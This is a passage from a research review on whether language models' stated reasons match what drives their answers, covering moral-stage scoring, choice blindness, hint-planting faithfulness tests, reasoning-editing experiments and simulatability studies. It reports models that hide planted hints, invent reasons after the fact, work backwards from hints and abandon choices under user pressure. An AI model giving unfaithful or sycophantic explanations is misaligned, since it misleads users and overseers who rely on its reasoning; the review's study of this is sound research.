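| 4 | Society depends on people obeying the law | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | A fair system of law would put life before property | 55% | 15% |
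| 6 | Everyone has a duty to save a life, whoever's it is | 31% | 5% |

86% of the models' responses reached the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, and no model averaged below 5. Asking for a moral philosopher's answer raised the average only from 5.20 to 5.61, a difference that could be due to chance.

Kasat and colleagues also recorded the models' choices. Some models regularly gave a high-stage justification for a choice that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4, a pattern they call moral decoupling. The gaps were largest in three mid-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. The researchers' hypothesis, which they call "moral ventriloquism", is that post-training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it. Confirming this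 would require evidence from inside the models.

The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the name suggests. Across the models, justifications and choices had an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched), so they mostly went together. The study also treats breaking a rule as the principled choice that should accompany a Stage 5 or 6 reason. But in the doctor's case, nearly all the models followed the rule and told the truth, and a patient's right to know is a good high-stage reason for doing so. Kohlberg scored reasons separately from verdicts because people can defend either verdict at any stage.

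The stage scores have problems too. Psychologists dispute Kohlberg's theory, and its highest stages closely resemble the talk of rights, dignity and universal principles that developers reward in post-training. The grader was also trained this way, so its scores may reflect vocabulary more than reasoning. Three different graders gave similar averages, but they could share this bias, and Kasat and colleagues did not check the scores against human ratings. The dilemmas are also among the most discussed in philosophy and psychology. Models have probably been trained on many polished essays about Heinz, and their answers might be less elevated for an everyday dispute, such as one over a parking space.

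The study's figures are unreliable on the exact size of the gap between models and people. It reports one measure of that gap as about 0.20 to 0.76 in one place and as above 0.60 for every model in another. Its main results put Stage 4 at 10% of all responses, but its breakdown by model shows Stage 4 only in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, at about 11% each, which would be under 2% of the total. It also credits its human baseline to the Moral Machine experiment, which collected people's choices about self-driving car crashes, not their reasons.

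Even so, nearly all the models scored high, though they varied widely in size and kind and some made choices that poorly matched their justifications. The test therefore barely distinguished between them.

### Knowing the considerations

The models' moral language may still have substance. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Models' ordinary answers had covered only about 60% to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, since a coherent answer need not mention everything relevant, so they asked the models to write the lists, as the philosophers had.

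On 100 cases, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' considerations. In a comparison covering 11 models, 5,748 considerations appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 only in a philosopher's.

Some of the models' earlier failures came from flaws in the philosophers' lists of criteria. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should be general enough to apply to different good answers. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

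The study used a language model to judge whether the points matched, and a longer list has more chances to match. Even so, the results are good evidence that models can identify many of the considerations that bear on a moral problem. They should be weighed against Kilov and colleagues' finding that several models were worse than people at spotting what matters in new cases.

A model's ability to list relevant considerations is weak evidence that those considerations guide its conduct. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' points. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored 53.5% against Gemini's 71.9%. If listing considerations barely separates a weak model from a strong one, it is unlikely to separate a model with grounded values from one without them.

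### Training a model to argue

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a model that learns to argue better also comes to judge better. The researchers trained a small version of the company's Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, using a logic program to check that no course of action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model argued each case from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics of duty. It wrote eight arguments at a time and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred.

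The model judged arguments reasonably well. On a separate collection of arguments that people had rated, it agreed with them on 78.5% of the pairs where it reached a steady verdict. After training, its answers used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. It also became more decisive. Swapping the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas reversed its choice 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% of the time after.

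Rewarding the model for good argument made its verdicts firmer but did not improve its moral judgement. When the researchers gave it everyday disputes told from each side in turn, it sided with the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A larger model with a more discerning judge might do better.

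### People who defend a choice they did not make

All these experiments involved a request for an argument. People more often give reasons to explain what they have already done, and such explanations can be false without being lies. Confabulation is giving a sincere-sounding reason that did not produce the choice it explains.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences they believed they had noticed, and nobody mentioned position.

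Jonathan Haidt, another psychologist, similarly argued that quick, automatic reactions produce most moral judgements and that reasoning mainly justifies them afterwards. In interviews around 2000, Haidt and colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who had sex once, in secret, with contraception and no regrets. Many students called it wrong and gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk of pregnancy. When the interviewer pointed this out, they often kept their verdict but admitted that they could not explain it, a response Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

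Critics think many of the students did have reasons, because they did not believe the story. In 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues reported that many people doubted the siblings would come to no harm, and that very little dumbfounding remained after accounting for these doubts. Someone who cites harm despite the story's assurances may be giving the reason that produced their judgement. The dispute matters less for models, because dumbfounding is visible only when a person runs out of things to say, and a model rarely does.

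Choice blindness experiments give clearer evidence because the experimenter knows what the person chose. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly switched the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. When they missed a switch, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. In a later version, researchers secretly reversed the positions people had marked on moral questions. People noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and some argued for the opposite of the position they had marked.

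Wu repeated the trick with a task that developers use in post-training. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better one and explained why. For four of each person's choices, the page that asked for an explanation showed the rejected reply, labeled as the participant's choice. People missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had picked an account of how the planet Venus came to be associated with the devil. This person was then shown the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

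The 91% figure probably overstates how completely the swaps fooled people. Some of those who reported nothing wrong still gave a reason that fitted the reply they had really chosen. Nine people who had flagged no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants also agreed with the existing ratings of these replies only 56% of the time, so many of the choices may have reflected hardly any preference, which would leave people little to remember.

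### The same trick on language models

Wu then tested 15 language models. Each compared two chatbot replies and explained its choice. The tester then told the model it had chosen the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first dismissed a reply as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as direct and focused after the false attribution. The model caught the pilot's other 99 false attributions.

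Most of these models did far better than the people, but they had an easier task. Wu's participants could not look back at what they had chosen, whereas the model's choice and explanation were still in the conversation. To test how much the explanation helped, Wu ran a version in which the model had stated only its choice. Acceptance of false attributions rose significantly in four of the 15 models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false attribution, and acceptance fell in one model.

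Wu's summary attributes the models' success to shallow text matching. That describes DeepSeek-R1 well, but not the six models that caught the error without an earlier explanation. They may have re-read the two replies and judged them again. That would be a sensible way to catch the error, but it would not involve any memory of having chosen.

Models that could reliably identify what they had chosen often abandoned it under pressure, which was a bigger problem than confusion about the choice. When the tester correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to change, 13 of the models abandoned the choice at a median rate of 91.4%.

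A model also treats an answer differently depending on whose it appears to be. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was biased towards keeping an earlier answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own. The bias almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. People also favour their past choices, but the model's bias depended on a label that anyone writing the prompt could change.

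### A secret choice that did not exist

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asked models to explain a choice that nobody had made. A user showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". After several more questions, the user asked which option it had chosen.

An ordinary language model's internal state depends only on the text so far, and the model produces the next word from that state. Every run of the game reached the last question with the same text, so the model was in the same state each time, and no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. Yet the two models in the study, versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, readily named an option when asked, and their answers ranged across all ten options.

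The models could keep to a choice once there was one. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov had them pick an option at random and then added the pick to the record, their later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

When the user asked why the model had chosen its option, the model likewise justified whichever option the record contained. In one condition the record also included a reason, that option 8 was even-numbered, and the models repeated it. When the record contained no reason, they could make one up, and either answer would look like an honest recollection.

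Picking a number is an artificial decision, and a person asked to explain one might also have nothing true to say. The scoring mainly checked which option each explanation named, so the experiment did little to test the quality of the reasons. But a model deciding whether to grant a refund has the customer's receipt and the shop's policy in front of it, and either could affect the decision and be correctly cited later. The model can also reuse what it computed while processing the earlier text, so some trace of how it decided may survive. However, an explanation that fits the choice is not evidence of such a trace, because in this experiment the explanations fitted choices that had no reason behind them.

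### People invent reasons too

People also defend choices they never made, which is a reason to doubt their explanations as well as a model's. A shopper explaining a preference for one of four identical pairs of stockings and a model explaining a secret number are both fitting a plausible story to a known outcome. The quality of either story does not show whether it is true.

People find some arguments harder to make than others, though. Guo and colleagues' evaluators valued the defences of sexist posts partly because they had struggled to think of any themselves. A fluent argument for an unusual position is therefore still better evidence about a person's values than about a model's.

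People's real preferences also leave traces that don't depend on a written record. Some of Wu's participants described the reply they had originally chosen even though the page showed the other one. People also caught far more reversals of their moral attitudes than switched faces. This would fit with people holding more firmly to views that matter to them, but the experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. People's explanations may still be inaccurate, but they have preferences separate from those explanations that can be detected.

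An invented reason can also influence later decisions. Wu cites experiments in which people defended a face that had been secretly switched for the one they chose, then preferred it in later choices. In others, secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. People who have explained a decision to colleagues may also feel bound to decide the next case the same way, if only because their colleagues will remember the explanation.

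A model usually starts a new conversation with no record of the reasons it gave in the last one, so those reasons can't constrain its new answers, though they might constrain later answers within the same conversation. A reason written before a decision is part of the text the model uses to decide, so it could affect the decision, unlike a reason written afterwards.

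## When a stated reason is the one that produced the answer

When a model writes its reasons before answering, it may use them to reach the answer, or they may make no difference to it. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the answer. If a model refuses to write a landlord's misleading advertisement and cites the tenants' losses, that explanation is faithful only if considering those losses helped produce the refusal.

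### Faithful, plausible, correct and sincere

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, but it is faithful only if it describes how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a model that reaches a correct medical diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explains it from textbook medicine. This plausible explanation may help a doctor check the diagnosis. But because the textbook reasoning did not produce the diagnosis, it doesn't show when copying will lead to a wrong one.

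A wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation. If a model makes an addition error and shows the incorrect sum, the reader can see where the answer came from.

Speakers are sincere if they mean what they say. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings were sincere, but their explanations were unfaithful. A model's unfaithful explanation isn't necessarily a lie either. To call it one, we would need evidence that the model had information about the real cause and withheld it.

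Researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning reflects what it computed. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and found that about 22% built a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

### Four criteria and a triangle

Barez and colleagues propose four criteria for faithful reasoning and illustrate them with a school maths problem. A user asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the third side (5² + 12² = 169 = 13²), then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

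Now someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question. The model may go through the same steps but copy the 32 into the last one and answer 32 cm, without mentioning the added line.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the answer of 32 cm fails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | Changing the third side to 14 cm in the working would presumably still leave 32 |
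| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the reasoning and not from something else | The 32 comes from the planted line |
| Completeness | The reasoning discloses every factor that was critical to the answer | It omits the planted line |
| Soundness | The steps meet the standards of good reasoning, such as correct arithmetic | The three lengths add up to 30 |

Relevance concerns single steps and dependence concerns the answer as a whole, so reasoning can fail one test and pass the other. In a case that Barez and colleagues cite, a model wrongly calculated the third side of a right triangle as 16, but later referred to "the hypotenuse length of 13" and got the perimeter right. Using 16 would have given 33. The answer may still have depended on the written reasoning in general, but not on the step that gave 16.

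A complete explanation includes the factors that mattered, but it doesn't have to include every calculation the model performed. A person explaining why they're selling their house can leave out how they read the estate agent's letter, but they can't leave out needing the money if that is why they're selling.

Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about soundness. They say that faithful reasoning doesn't strictly need it, because a model can reason badly, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary. Their first position is better. If the model had written that it was taking the total from the question, its explanation would have been faithful even though its reasoning was poor.

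### Reasons that could produce an answer

A reader could work out an answer from a good argument for it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls this property sufficiency and distinguishes it from necessity, which requires that the model use the argument.

Reasoning is sufficient if H(A | C) is low. This is the entropy of the answer A given the reasoning C, or how much uncertainty about the answer remains after reading the reasoning. The entropy is 2 bits if the reasoning leaves four answers equally likely, and zero if it leaves only one possible answer. Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the reasoning to a different model and checking how confidently that model predicts the answer.

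Reasoning is necessary if changing C changes A. Nobody can establish this by reading a transcript, because a model that did not use its reasoning could produce the same transcript as one that did. The working for the triangle is sufficient, since it leads any reader to 30 cm, but a model that had memorised the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 might write the same working. The arguments in the previous section, for and against the same sexist post or conspiracy theory, were often sufficient too, but models wrote them to defend positions they had been assigned.

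Jia and colleagues also define reasoning as complete when I(P; A | C) is close to zero. This means that once someone has read the reasoning, reading the prompt would barely help them predict the answer. It is a weaker condition than the one Barez and colleagues set. Reasoning that ends with "the perimeter is 32 cm" counts as complete because it states the answer, even though it doesn't show where the 32 came from.

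Experiments on very small models show how a model can come to write steps that it doesn't use. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained such models from scratch on sums like 2 × 9 − 19, each followed by an intermediate step (18 − 19) and an answer. With clean training data, a model could get every answer right by using either the step or the original sum. The models learned to use the step, which was simpler. When enough of the training steps contained random errors, the models learned to use the original sum instead. They still wrote a step, but replacing it hardly changed their answers.

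### Planting a hint

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers give a model a reason for its answer, then check whether the model mentions it.

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
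4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint, and report the share that does.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by arranging the example questions in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often chose that letter for the next question too, which reduced their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

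Those models had learned to reason step by step mainly by imitation. Later models received extra training in long reasoning, which might have made their accounts more accurate. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these later models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

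Several newer models acknowledge hints more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed an answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly.

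DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in this study, almost twice the 2025 figure, although it was nominally the same model. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The standard can make a large difference, since two scoring methods gave 68.3% and 98.9% for the same replies from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. These percentages are useful for comparing models within one study, but a rise from one study to the next is weak evidence of progress.

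Acknowledgement also varied widely with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of the professor's opinions and 35.5% of the hints that the model had given the same answer before. The hints they acknowledged less often are closer to what appears in moral questions, because people asking for advice often mention their own opinion or an expert's but rarely include a stolen answer key.

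By a rough keyword count, models also mentioned hints in 87.5% of their reasoning texts on average, but in only 28.6% of their final replies to the user. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its replies. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the reply will often miss a factor that the model had written down.

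The test has a weakness at step 3, because a model whose answer varies between two options may switch to the hinted one by chance. In that case, the hint had no influence for it to acknowledge. Asking each question several times without the hint would show how often this happens, but Young asked only once.

Disclosing a hint may also be different from using the reasoning. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged 89.4% of the hints that changed its answers, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, which acknowledged 54.3%. They then blocked each model's access to its own reasoning when it answered. This changed the DeepSeek model's answers more, even though it had acknowledged hints less often. Jia and colleagues conclude that blocking is an unreliable measure of whether the reasoning was necessary. Another explanation is that Qwen disclosed more while DeepSeek relied more on its reasoning,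 and a comparison of two models can't settle which explanation is right.

### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting errors

Researchers test whether a model uses its reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using an Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question.

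In one test, researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once. If the model gives the same answer with none of its reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning made no difference to the answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

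In another test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's working and let it continue from there. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the correct share with at least four is 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% to 20%. In this case the model plainly used the written step, because it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

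Reasoning might also help by giving a model more text to process before it answers. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve this model's accuracy, so the content of the reasoning mattered. But Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which models learned to benefit from meaningless filler.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks tested. A more capable model can answer more questions without writing anything down, which suggests that this reliance depends on how hard a task is for that model.

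Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this directly. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or carry it through to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of errors carried through.

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
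|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Difficult reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The answers from Google's Gemma depended more on the written steps in tasks where it was less accurate. It had originally answered 86.5% of the maths problems, 74.8% of the exam questions and 57.9% of the puzzles correctly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the errors in the maths problems were altered numbers or operations, while the others were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore added the missing combinations, in which difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. Gemma carried through only 6.5% of false statements in school maths, but 64.5% of numerical errors in a harder set of arithmetic problems.

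The pattern also held for Meta's Llama, but less clearly for the DeepSeek model, whose training in reasoning seems to have taught it to check its work. All three models are small. Two people checked a sample of Gemma's results and found that it had carried through 24% of the errors in the puzzles, compared with 44% in the automatic labels. That was still more than the 15% they found for exam questions and the zero for school maths.

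Carrying an error through doesn't always mean a model was working step by step. Gemma carried through 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts". Factual questions seldom require a chain of deductions, so Gemma may have followed the false statements there because its own answers were uncertain.

All these tests share a problem, which Barez and colleagues acknowledge. The model would probably not have written the altered text itself, so its answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the altered step mattered.

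### Tracing what happens inside the model

Changing the text of a stated reason shows whether it affects the answer, but researchers have to examine the model's activations to study whether it describes the computation that produced the answer.

Barez and colleagues describe two cases that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced in 2025. In one, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation ending in 4, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

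In the other case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of its computation resembled a memorised table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. It gave the explanation that people usually give, although no hint had pushed it towards a false account.

Such tracing is laborious and covers only a few examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a quicker method on five small models. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers had a model answer a question directly and then again after writing its reasoning, and noted which concepts were active at the moment of answering both times. Then they removed these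 shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

On average, removing the shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap in a given case poorly predicted how much the shared concepts contributed to the answer. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some concepts that affected the answer were missing from the written reasoning.

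Likewise, if a moral concept such as fairness were active both when a model reasoned about a dilemma and when it decided, a researcher would still have to remove the concept and see whether the decision changed.

Wang and colleagues used only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Reasoning was probably least necessary in these cases, so the results may not hold for harder questions.

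### What an omission proves

When a model fails to mention a hint, its stated reasoning may be false or merely incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests do not distinguish between the two. A model computes in many parallel streams, and any readable account must leave out most of that computation. Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which left out the hint in at least 80% of cases, and then examined those omissions in other ways.

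When researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. So some of the reasoning that didn't mention the hint still affected the answer.

The researchers also tried repeated sampling. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions, while the other two models stayed below 50%. But a user normally sees one attempt, and a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its attempts has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶). When the hint was a hidden label or a mark beside the correct option, extra attempts hardly increased how often these models mentioned it, which suggests that lack of space was not the only reason they left it out.

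Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To measure the second route, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint, attached it to the original question without the hint, and measured how much more likely the hinted answer became:

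indirect effect = p(hinted answer | plain question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(hinted answer | plain question, original reasoning)

This effect was above zero for the professor hint in all three models on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. So the reasoning helped determine the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen.

This shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but it should not reassure someone who wants to know why a model reached its verdict. The professor's opinion had shaped an argument that looked independent, and that argument then led to the professor's answer. By the criteria of Barez and colleagues, the answer depended on the reasoning, but the reasoning was incomplete.

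Zaman and Srivastava also used a language model to detect mentions of hints, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their analyses on cases in which no word of the hint appeared and reached the same conclusions.

Others defend written reasoning by arguing that some tasks can't be done without it. Barez and colleagues cite Scott Emmons and colleagues, who argue that a model has to write out a complicated plan to carry it out, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching a harmful plan. Jia and Mu's results support the general idea, since errors in the text affected the answer most where the model needed the text. But reasoning that a model needs for one part of a task may still leave out what decided another part. Whether people can use such reasoning to predict a model's next decision and whether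 training can make it more faithful are separate questions.

### Moral questions may not need written reasoning

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with a correct answer. Applying them to moral questions is therefore an inference, which runs as follows.

1. Written reasoning constrains a model's answer most where the model could not reach that answer without it.
2. A model can usually reach a moral verdict without writing any reasoning.
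3. So the reasons a model writes before a moral verdict will often do little to determine it.

The second step has fairly direct support. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning mode on and off (or, for Gemini 3 Flash, set to a minimum). The reply had to state the verdict before the reasons, so with the mode off a model usually chose its verdict before writing any reasons. Switching the mode on changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

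Reasoning appeared to change the models' verdicts less often than the ethical theory they claimed to be applying, which changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios. But repeating a question in the same mode also changed the verdict in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the theory in 4 to 22, so chance may account for many of the changes that seemed to come from reasoning.

Madur chose light reasoning settings, and some of the models hardly reasoned at all. Claude averaged 33 tokens, a sentence or two. Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639 and still kept 91% of its verdicts, which is better evidence that the verdicts didn't depend on the reasoning.

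An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the reasoning had no influence, since a model might reach the same verdict with or without reasoning. Reasoning may also matter more where the verdict is less obvious. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten when they reasoned first. Part of that rise is to be expected, because the scenarios were picked for disagreement, some of which was accidental and would disappear on a second try.

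*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports a more direct test, which counts against the strongest version of the inference. It examined whether models act on their own moral judgements when something pushes them the other way. Deliberating first moved a model's actions towards its judgement. For OLMo-3, an open model, the probability of violating the moral norm was about 11 percentage points lower after deliberation than after meaningless filler cut off in the same way. About a third of the effect came from merely naming the norm, so a reminder explains only part of the result.

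That experiment usually cut OLMo-3 off before it had finished reasoning. When the researchers let it continue in 16 scenarios, it made the same decision in 12, and the other four decisions did not all change in the same direction. The early part of the reasoning seems to have largely determined its decisions.

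## Whether a model's reasons predict its next decisions

If a model's stated reason drives its decision, knowing the reason should help someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases much better than knowing the decision alone. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application and says the applicant's income is too low. A reader would then expect the model to recommend approval if the same applicant had a higher income, and to recommend rejection again if only their job title changed.

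Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers to related cases after reading its explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a silly rule, since it would block questions about bath bombs, but if the explanation is accurate, a user knows exactly when to expect a refusal. An explanation can therefore score well on simulatability even if the rule it describes is bad.

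### Measuring what an explanation adds

An observer can often guess a model's next answer without any explanation, because similar cases tend to get similar answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared how accurately observers predicted a model's answers with and without its explanation:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

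Suppose observers predict 70 of 100 answers correctly without the explanation and 79 with it. Their errors fall from 30 to 21, a gain of 9/30, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, zero would mean the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain would mean observers did worse with it.

Dividing by the room for improvement makes easy and hard tasks comparable, since a rise from 90% to 93% is also a gain of 30%. But when observers already make few errors, a tiny change in accuracy produces a large gain. The gain also reflects only the net change, so nine fewer errors could mean nine corrections, or fifteen corrections and six new mistakes.

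### Eighteen models explain their answers

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models in early 2026. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contained records about people, and the model had to predict, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars.

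In the six sets of records, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once given only the first answer and once given the explanation as well.

Explanations helped the predictors with all 18 models. The gain ranged from 11% for the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement. Explanations from larger Qwen models were more useful than those from smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

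In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time there, while Claude cited her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. In a second version of the case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both of these answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

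Usually, though, switching explanations made little difference. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. Across the five families, the gain was 30% to 36% with the model's own explanation and 28% to 33% with the substitute. The model's own explanation was better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the substitute still provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was information another model could supply. For example, nearly any explanation of a diabetes diagnosis will mention blood sugar.

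Explanations also made the predictors less likely to wrongly expect the model to change its answer. In cases where the model kept its answer, the predictors made this mistake 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. A confident explanation might reduce this error even if it gave the wrong reason.

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though their count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without them. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed its prediction when she was black and divorced, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. This doesn't seem to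 have been the usual pattern, since explanations across the income cases were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. They misled more often when education or occupation changed.

### Four men, four women and a car without brakes

The explanations helped least with moral dilemmas. The average gain across the models was 6% for the self-driving car cases, compared with 43% for diabetes. The explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made the predictions worse. Reading Gemma 3 12B's explanations increased the predictors' errors by about 30%.

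A smaller test used questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver was incompetent. The gains were again low, at 9% for Qwen 3 32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B. Mayne and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in many ways, so moral content may not explain the lower gains.

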